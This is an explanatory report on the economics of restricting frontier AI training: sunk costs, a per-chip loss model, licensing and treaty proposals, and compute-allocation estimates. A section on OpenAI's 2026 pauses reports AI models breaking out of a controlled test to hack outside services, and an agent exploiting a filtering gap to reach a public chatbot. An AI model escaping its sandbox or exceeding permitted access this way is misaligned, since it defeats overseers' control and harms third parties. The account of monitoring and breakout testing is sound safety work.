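# Can AI data centers be put to other uses if frontier training is restricted?

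## The sunk-cost objection and the reply that compute is reusable

An AI data center houses thousands of specialized chips, along with the power supply, cooling and networking they need. Developers use these sites to train new AI models and to run finished models for customers. Suppose a company has built one to train a model more capable than any that exists. It has installed the chips, signed the power contract and paid most of the bills. If its government forbids the training run a week before it would start, what has the company lost?

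If frontier training were restricted, some people would say that a company that had built data centers for it would lose everything it spent, and others that it would lose little because the chips can do something else. The sums are large. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects the largest cloud companies to spend around $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Restrictions are also being proposed. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his proposed checkpoints, which would require a developer whose model crosses a defined level of capability to show evidence of safety before taking it further.

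### What the chips do all day

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, a developer passes huge quantities of text and other data through the model, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The developer repeats this for weeks or months. Thousands of chips split the work and must keep exchanging results, so the network between them matters nearly as much as the chips.

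Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. The model's weights stay fixed, and a small group of chips can handle one customer's request without waiting for the other chips in the data center.

Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, mixes training and inference. The developer sets the model a task, lets it make many attempts, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and adjusting the weights is training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) therefore counts the attempts, called rollouts, as part of a company's internal inference. So a cluster bought for training may already spend much of its time on work that uses the chips much as serving customers does.

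The final training run, which produces the released model, is only part of a developer's R&D compute. The rest goes to experiments, generating data to train other models, and runs that the developer abandons. "Frontier training" here means training, including reinforcement learning, at or beyond the level of the most capable existing models.

Training brings in no money by itself. The developer pays for it now and hopes to recover the cost later by selling inference on the new model. A training cluster's income is best understood as its rental value, which is what others would pay to use the chips or the site over their remaining life.

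### Who raises the objection, and who answers it

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, wrote in May 2026 that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and credited AI with 75% of the country's growth in the first quarter, according to Bove (2026) in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*. While still in office, he had warned that reversing AI investment would risk a recession, according to Asianet Newsable. After Amodei's call in September, Trump told critics of AI and data centers not to kill the golden goose, in posts that Business Today reprinted in *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*.

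Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the financial firm Ameriprise, made a more careful version of the point in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. He said that slower AI development probably means lower capital spending, and that any slowdown would reset profit expectations for all the companies that supply the boom.

Larsen and Dean, by contrast, propose that AI companies move compute from research that makes models more capable to serving customers and safety work. In their illustrative example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) includes the same idea in its definition of "pacing", which could mean, for example, capping R&D compute while companies continue to deploy AI. Larsen and Dean want to delay dangerous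 capabilities, and Parrack is asking about American national security, so neither proposal is meant to protect investments. Neither shows that customers would pay for all the extra inference.

In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the asset manager Invesco identifies better models and wider adoption as drivers of demand for compute. It concedes that a slowdown threatens better models, but expects adoption to keep growing as today's capabilities get cheaper.

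Three Berkeley professors also argue, in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, that a pause on frontier training would let countries keep the economic benefits of inference. They would halt production of chips that can train models, build chips that can only run approved ones, and then phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. The economy would keep its AI services under this plan, but the cluster in the opening example would earn inference income for a few years and then be phased out. The plan is therefore a weak reply to the sunk-cost objection, because continued AI services don't help the owners of existing chips unless those chips can be reused.

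### Money already spent

The objection has two versions, and people switch between them without noticing. In the spent-money version, training should continue because stopping now would waste the billions already spent. In the lost-income version, it should continue because the data centers would lose future income under the restriction.

The objection is a fallacy when it rests on money already spent. A sunk cost cannot be recovered under any option, so it cannot favor one option over another. Heath (1995) gives the rule that economists teach, which is to ignore past costs and choose the action whose future benefits most outweigh its future costs.

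People find that hard. The classic demonstration is *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). The researchers enlisted the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for the Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season. After each buyer said they wanted a ticket, the seller charged them the normal $15, $13 or $8, chosen at random, and explained the discounts as a promotion. The researchers excluded six buyers who had come as couples, because couples decide together whether to go. They then collected color-coded ticket stubs after each of ten plays.

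Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Once they had bought their tickets, all three groups could see the same plays on the same evenings at no further charge, so the price paid should have made no difference. Over the last five plays the gap was no longer significant.

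The experiment is elegantly designed, but its result is rather weak. The tests comparing the groups were one-tailed, meaning they looked for a difference only in the predicted direction, and they only just reached the usual threshold for significance. In the overall analysis, the only significant factor was the half of the season. The same article reports a questionnaire experiment that found a much larger effect and is closer to the case of a data center. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million on a radar-evading plane and was 90% finished when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would pay for the last 10%. When the same plane was only a proposal, with $1 million left to spend and nothing yet spent on the plane, 10 of 60 (17%) would fund it. These were hypothetical choices by students, but a difference that large is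 unlikely to be due to chance.

Industries can use the sunk-cost effect deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear executive who planned to get plants under construction before opponents could organize, because by then "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Nothing suggests that AI companies build data centers for this reason. Still, every finished site makes the objection based on money already spent more persuasive, though no more valid.

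Some sound reasoning resembles the sunk-cost fallacy. If a cluster is 90% complete, finishing it may well be right, because the remaining tenth of the cost buys all of the income. The reason to finish is the low future cost, not the money already spent. The students' mistake was to finish a plane that would not sell.

None of the speakers, including Sacks and Saglimbene, argues purely from money already spent. They all talk about growth or profits still to come, and even the golden goose metaphor is about future gains. A critic who dismisses their arguments as the sunk-cost fallacy is therefore answering a claim they did not make.

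### Income still to come

The reasoning behind the lost-income version is sound. If a restriction reduces what a cluster will earn from now on, that is a real cost of the restriction, and an honest government would weigh it against the benefits. The size of that cost depends partly on how well the cluster can be reused.

Only the unrecoverable part of a cost is sunk. The cost of a theater ticket that nobody will buy from you is wholly sunk once you pay it, while most of the cost of a delivery van is not, because you can sell the van or use it to deliver something else. The economist Oliver Williamson used the term asset specificity for how much value an asset loses when it moves to another use or user. A railway tunnel is highly specific. Williamson also observed that specificity can come from an asset's location, or from its owner having built it for one customer. Two identical chips can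 therefore differ in specificity if one is in a city and the other is at a remote site built for a single developer.

A stranded asset is one that loses value before the end of its expected life because rules, technology or demand changed. The loss can be partial. The better a cluster's alternative use, the less of its cost is sunk and the less value it can lose under a ban on training.

The reuse reply is therefore relevant to the lost-income version of the objection but not, logically, to the spent-money version, which fails whether or not the compute can be reused. Reuse may still make the spent-money version less persuasive psychologically. Arkes and Blumer trace the sunk-cost effect to people's wish not to appear wasteful, and a cluster busy serving customers does not look like waste.

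The reply does not answer one part of the lost-income version. When Sacks says that AI accounts for most of the growth in the economy, he means new investment. According to the official statistics that Bove cites, investment in information-processing equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of the first quarter's 2% growth. Those categories include much software and research that has little to do with AI. Capital Economics, using a narrower count and a different period, told CBS News that AI investment added about 0.3 points in 2025. Whichever figure is closer to the truth, a chip installed last year adds nothing to this year's investment, whether it trains models or serves customers. Reuse could even reduce new investment, since a company that can move its old training chips to inference needs to order fewer new ones.

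### The loss on a single chip

For assets that already exist, the loss from a restriction is:

*L* = *V*₀ − *V*₁ + *C*

*V*₀ is the present value of the income the asset would earn without the restriction. *V*₁ is the present value of its income in the best use the restriction permits, and *C* is the cost of converting it to that use. Income is net of spending on electricity, repairs and staff. Present value counts later income for less, so at a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today.

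Suppose an owner has just paid $30,000 for a chip. In training, it would bring in $12,000 a year for three years, then $5,000 a year for two years of lighter work. The dollar amounts in this example are invented, but the pattern follows estimates by experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), who say a chip can train large models for between 18 months and three years and do less intensive work for several years after that. The restriction takes effect on the first day. The best permitted use, running existing models for customers, would bring in $9,000 a year for the first three years and the same $5,000 afterward. Conversion costs $1,000.

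| Year | Income if training is allowed | Income in the best permitted use | Difference | Present value of the difference at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $2,727 |
| 2 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $2,479 |
| 3 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $2,254 |
| 4 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |

*V*₀ is about $36,360 and *V*₁ is about $28,900, a difference of $7,460. Adding the cost of conversion brings the loss to $8,460, a little under a quarter of what the chip would have been worth.

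The calculation doesn't use the $30,000 purchase price, so the restriction would cost the owner the same $8,460 if the chip had cost $50,000. Of that loss, about $2,100 is money the owner spent on the chip and will not recover, because the chip will bring in $27,900 after conversion. The other $6,360 is profit that the owner expected and will not get. On these numbers, saying that the restriction "wastes" a $30,000 chip overstates the unrecovered spending by a factor of about 14.

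If the permitted use earns $6,000 a year instead of $9,000 in the first three years, the loss rises to about $15,900. If there is no permitted use, the loss is the whole $36,360. The loss depends almost entirely on what customers will pay for the alternative, and that price could fall if every developer had to look for customers in the same month.

The length of the ban also matters. If it lasts only two weeks, leaving the chip idle gives up about $460 of income, while converting it costs $1,000 and earns back about $350, so the owner should leave it idle. With these figures, conversion pays for itself only if the restriction lasts longer than about six weeks.

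*V*₀ deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it is a forecast and the people best placed to make it have already invested. In another of Arkes and Blumer's experiments, students who imagined having already spent $10 million on the doomed plane put its chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among students who had spent nothing. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that if spending continues at its current level, the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which he thinks very unlikely. If he is right, some of the income that a restriction seems to destroy would never have arrived, and a loss estimate based on the companies' own plans will be too high.

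The formula also covers only effects on the owner. Any benefits the public lost and any harms it avoided because the model was not trained have to be weighed separately in the decision.

For a real restriction and a real stock of data centers, the assessment goes like this:

1. Define what the restriction forbids, including whether it reaches reinforcement learning and experiments.
2. Measure how much compute that frees.
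3. Test whether the freed clusters can do other work, and what conversion would cost.
4. Find out who would pay for that work, and at what price once all the freed capacity is on offer.
5. Add up the loss.
6. Check that a repurposed cluster still delivers the restraint that the restriction was for.
7. Decide who bears the loss that remains.

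## Defining what the restriction forbids

A restriction on AI development could range from one company postponing one training run to a worldwide ban on running advanced models. An owner's loss depends on *V*₁, the income a cluster can still earn from activities the rules allow, so estimating the loss requires knowing what the rules forbid. The table lists five restrictions, from narrowest to widest.

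| Restriction | What it stops | What existing clusters may still do | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back one large run | One planned run, or one stage of it | Everything else, including smaller training runs and serving customers | The developer of the delayed model |
| Licensing or capping runs above a FLOP threshold | Training above a set number of operations, unless a regulator approves it | Train smaller models, run small experiments, serve customers | Owners of the largest training clusters |
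| Restricting all frontier R&D | Final training runs, and also the experiments and data generation behind them | Serve existing models, do computing unrelated to frontier AI | Developers, whose research fills much of their capacity |
| Halting new data centers or chips | Construction, grid connections or chip production | Everything they do now, including frontier training | Owners of unfinished sites, and chip makers |
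| Restricting inference as well | Running some or all advanced models, as well as training them | Run approved models, do computing unrelated to AI | Almost every owner |

A restriction that affects more companies doesn't always hurt existing cluster owners more. A halt to construction affects the whole industry, but a working cluster can keep running as before and may earn more because competitors can't add capacity. A cap on large training runs might affect only a handful of companies, but it rules out the use for which some of them built their biggest sites.

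The length of the restriction matters too. For the invented $30,000 chip in the earlier example, converting it to other work paid off only if the restriction lasted longer than about six weeks. Companies and researchers have tried or proposed restrictions lasting from days to decades.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

The best-documented cases are pauses that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, imposed on itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services, and that OpenAI paused development over safety for the first time.

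OpenAI first stopped some inference, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). It immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

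It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In that time it strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Separately, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller training runs and tests.

Meanwhile, a second concern arose. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI left many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments, and gave safety and alignment work priority in the move.

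The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though on September 1 the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Customers kept their service throughout. While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter that "this is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." In the same issue, it announced that it had joined a data center project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio.

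The September pause was shorter but covered more kinds of work. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, without live internet access, for information about a specific person. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it found a gap in the network's filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, it then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and done more testing. Tool use means letting a model act through other software, such as a web browser.

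That wording could be read to include customers' use of those models. The clearest statement that the pause did not cover customers' use is in 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. It describes the pause as limited to internal development, with ChatGPT and the public API, through which other companies' software uses the models, running normally. OpenAI's later announcement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, supports that reading, since it says the company resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on October 1.

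The September pause is over. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same date. The 11 days are counted from the incident on September 20. OpenAI announced the wider halt on September 25, and if that halt also began then, most of the work stopped for only six days. The company will not resume the run in which the agent escaped, so it has lost the computing already put into it. 北京商报 reported that OpenAI plans to start a new run with more safety training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

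OpenAI appears to have published no figure for idle chips in either pause, and it hasn't disclosed whether any chips stood idle. Its August post mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate doesn't cover idle chips. OpenAI clearly used some of the freed capacity. It ran smaller training jobs during the August slowdown, and in September it set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems.

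The new safeguards also use chips. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. If 30,000 of a developer's chips were running monitored inference, the monitoring would need the equivalent of about 6,000 more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company had not disclosed how much of its total compute it now monitors, so nobody outside it can work out how many chips the monitoring takes. A law that allowed training to continue under close monitoring would free less compute than a plain ban, because the monitoring would use some of it.

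These pauses show that a developer can stop parts of frontier training without cutting off its customers. They are weaker evidence about what a legal ban would cost, because OpenAI chose which work to stop and when to restart it, and could protect its income. Both pauses were also too short to show whether the idle part of a cluster could earn money from other work. A company that expects to resume training in two weeks has little reason to look for outside customers.

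### Capping or licensing large runs

Laws are more likely to define the forbidden activity by size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training above a threshold. It notes that regulatory proposals often use two kinds of threshold. One limits the total arithmetic in a single training run to 10²⁵ FLOP. The other limits a cluster's speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, whatever the cluster is used for, which is about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the chip's usual rating.

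Whether the law licenses training runs or clusters matters a great deal to a data center's owner. Suppose a company with a cluster of 120,000 H100-equivalents stops training and serves customers instead. It no longer needs a license if the law covers training runs, but if the law covers clusters, it still needs one, and all its income from the site depends on the regulator's approval. The proposal seems to include both kinds of control, since it would cap training runs and also restrict who may operate data-center-scale clusters.

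Some of the proposed controls would be built into the chips. A FLOP cap would limit how much computing a chip could contribute to a run. Offline licensing would make a chip's operation depend on a valid license, even without an internet connection. A third control would limit which other chips a chip can connect to. This could suit data center owners fairly well, because inference doesn't need thousands of chips working together. Offline licensing is riskier for them, because a chip whose license lapsed might stop serving customers too. The paper acknowledges that not all these mechanisms are ready, particularly those that need hardware changes, so a restriction in the near future would have to rely on inspections and reporting for most existing chips.

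A regulator could instead use a model's abilities as the trigger, as Amodei's checkpoints would. This might match the danger better, but it gives owners less warning. A developer can calculate the FLOP in a run before it buys any chips, but OpenAI changed its view of Astra after a few days of tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute threshold partly because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. They would still use tests of general ability to decide when to lower the threshold, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

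### A draft treaty with much lower limits

The most detailed proposal for a long halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would cap training and limit both research and where chips may be located, but existing models could stay in use. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

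Under the treaty, governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, hand over its code and data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Reinforcement learning would count as training under all of these limits.

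Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100 chips, the most that the treaty would leave unmonitored, would take to reach the two main thresholds. Scaling up their assumptions gives the times for a site with 100,000 H100s.

| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Reporting and approval begin | 7.3 days | 1.7 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of older models begins | 73 days | 17 minutes |
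| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training begins | 2 years | 2.8 hours |

For the largest sites, the draft would come close to banning training as their owners now practice it. A site with 100,000 H100s could in principle fill its time with about 3,100 runs a year, each just below the upper threshold, but inspectors from two rival governments would have to approve every run in person. Even at the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that other proposals use, which is ten times higher, a run would occupy the site for only 28 hours.

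The upper threshold is also well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure deliberately because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and training methods keep improving. The limit would therefore also affect companies that have never tried to build the most capable model. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, including for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The amount of specialized training that could continue on large clusters would depend on how readily it granted them.

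The treaty would also require each country to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover small companies and universities too. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned if they did only non-AI work or permitted AI work, such as running old models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, since cloud customers already work that way.

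The rules on moving and selling chips also affect their value. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and get it approved. Sales among member countries would normally be approved, but countries outside the treaty could not buy, leaving a struggling owner with fewer possible buyers. Owners would also need permission to resell parts from broken or surplus chips. The draft asks countries to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computer hardware, which could force owners to split up mixed sites. Scher and colleagues concede that this is not strictly necessary, and that separating the hardware might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

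A cap on training would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would produce a model that needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft would therefore ban research that advances toward superintelligence or that could defeat the treaty's inspections. Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only training methods on an approved list. Governments would enforce the research ban through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering.

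The research ban would restrict cluster owners further, on top of the training cap. A cap alone might let a developer's experiments continue at a smaller scale, but a research ban would stop many of them whatever their size. The third restriction in the table, Larsen and Dean's proposal, also limits research, but it caps the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research instead of targeting kinds of research. Companies could probably still improve the services they build on existing models, because the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts.

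Scher and colleagues say they want people to keep using those models. Whether such reuse is compatible with the treaty's purpose depends partly on whether inspectors can distinguish inference from training, which is difficult. If they can, serving customers would be the main remaining use for the large sites. The draft treaty would allow modest further training of older models, up to 10²³ FLOP a run. That might be enough to fix faults or add a specialty, but probably not to keep customers who want steadily better models.

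The draft contains little about compensating owners. In the commentary on moving chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government might use its power to take private property for public purposes, for which the Constitution requires compensation. That would help an owner whose chips the government seized. Whether it would help the owner of a large data center who kept every chip but could no longer train with them, the more common case under this treaty, is less clear. Scher and colleagues accept elsewhere that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they do not estimate them.

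The halt could last for decades. Chips installed today would wear out or become obsolete long before it ended, so their owners could not wait as OpenAI did. They would have to earn what they could from permitted uses over the rest of the chips' lives.

### Halting new construction

Texas paused grid approvals for data centers in August 2026, which restricts building rather than training. Sites waiting for a connection may have to wait longer or find their own power, but sites that are already connected can still train frontier models, serve customers or do anything else that was legal before.

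The losses therefore fall on people who have spent money but cannot yet earn any. Finishing a cluster that is 90% complete normally makes sense, but if the site can't get power, the last tenth of the spending earns nothing until the pause ends, and the chips lose value in the meantime. The owner of a finished cluster nearby might gain, since customers who would have used the new site need another one.

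Limits on chip production would have a similar effect on existing owners, at least at first. The draft treaty would halt production only at factories that inspectors could not monitor. The Berkeley professors' plan would go further. Its halt to production would make existing training chips scarcer and probably more valuable, but its later phase-out would eventually remove that value.

A construction halt would not directly stop frontier training. A company with enough chips could carry on with its next model, although it would have less room to grow. The halt might be sufficient for someone concerned about electricity prices, but someone mainly concerned about a dangerous training run next year would need a different restriction.

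### Restricting inference as well

The argument that data centers could be reused depends on inference remaining legal. If a government banned running the most capable models, a large cluster could no longer offer its most valuable product. It might still run older models, which would probably earn less, or do scientific computing, if its chips suit the work. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could also require owners to keep chips switched off if no use of them was safe.

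Such a rule could be partial. OpenAI planned to offer Astra to the public while limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers, which would restrict one kind of use and leave most of the model's market intact. OpenAI's September pause went further and halted internal tool use for its most capable models. A similar rule for customers would hurt the market far more, because it would shut down the agents that browse the web or write and run code for them.

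Scher and colleagues leave inference mostly unrestricted because they expect the treaty to be in place before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If running an existing model could cause a catastrophe, they argue, governments would need to control inference as well as training. Less than a year after they published the draft in November 2025, OpenAI classified Astra as critical for hacking, then judged its safeguards good enough for release. A government that accepted that judgment could let data centers keep serving Astra during a halt to training. Otherwise, it would have to restrict Astra too, and the data centers would have to run older, weaker models.

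## Measuring how much compute a restriction would free

A restriction frees the chips that the forbidden work was using. No developer publishes a full account of how it uses its chips, so outside researchers estimate the amount of compute freed in stages. They start with the world's stock of AI chips, then estimate the share used by the leading developers, the share of that used for R&D, and the share of R&D compute used for final training runs. An error at any stage carries through to the later ones. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on trends in AI.

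### The world's stock

Epoch AI counts chips by adding up sales from financial reports, company disclosures, and coverage by analysts and the press (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). By that count, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Some of those chips were still in boxes or half-built data centers. If installation takes three months after a sale, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025; if it takes six months, about 12 million were. The sales count can also change a lot when a company releases new information. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after switching to Amazon's own figures, according to its *Changelog*.

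An H100-equivalent compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work, and does not account for differences in memory and networking. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. Two fleets with the same count of H100-equivalents can therefore differ substantially in how many customers they could serve after a restriction.

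### The share that five developers use

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these shares don't show who uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from companies like these, while Google and Meta use many of their chips for advertising and other business.

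Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference together. The five include Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which are the AI labs of Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch gives a range that it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

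| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, and a rough guess at the lab's share |
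| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | The size of its main data centers |

The OpenAI estimate is among the most reliable because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power capacity into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling.

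Epoch then checked this estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at that year's rental prices, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power capacity. The largest remaining uncertainty is whether OpenAI's power figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch puts a 10% chance on the whole building, in which case the fleet would be just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

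The 1.4-gigawatt power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI had an interest in how its competitor looked. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that its chips were cheaper. A total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 at the time.

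The figures for Google and Meta depend on guesses about how each company divides its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch thinks about 3.4 million of them were running. Google's finance chief has said that half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% of the total, but it would not be surprised by anything from a third to two thirds. For Meta, Epoch's self-described "vibe-sy" estimate is that just over half of the chips go to the AI lab and the rest are used to recommend posts and advertisements.

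The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of a world stock of 16 million. If only 12 million were running, the share would be about 47%, after reducing the figures for Google and Meta because slower installation would have left them with fewer working chips too. Without that adjustment, it would be 51%. Epoch concluded in May that the five companies together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and its September figures are consistent with that.

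The 2025 totals are already out of date, and a restriction imposed now would free far more chips than they imply. SpaceXAI has since rented one of its main data centers, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. The proportions probably change more slowly than the totals.

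### How much goes to R&D

Based on reported figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for customers. R&D took about $8 billion of the year's spending, or around 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that R&D took a larger share in 2024, about $5 billion of a $6.8 billion cloud bill, or nearly three quarters.

The even split is based on OpenAI's power figures, which probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch thinks these chips could add up to 25% to the fleet. Counting them could lower the R&D share to about 40%, but OpenAI could not have moved them to research anyway.

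There is newer and better evidence for Anthropic. On October 26, 2026, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware used the filing to work out where the money went.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
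|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free use of its models, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The last two rows are the outlet's estimates. "Internal use" covers Anthropic's own staff running its models, some of which a ban on frontier R&D might still allow. The company treats its compute as one pool and has not disclosed how it classifies use as research or serving customers. Still, the filing shows that the share of compute that went to paying customers fell between the two periods while Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold, so a developer's sales can grow without inference taking a larger share of its compute.

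The split may have shifted again since June. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing put Anthropic's short-term compute at $5 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic buys short-term capacity, usually at a higher price, when customers want more than its regular supply can handle. If most of the $5 billion went to serving customers, the R&D share of its spending probably dropped below 66%. The R&D share of its chips would have dropped less, because short-term chips cost more.

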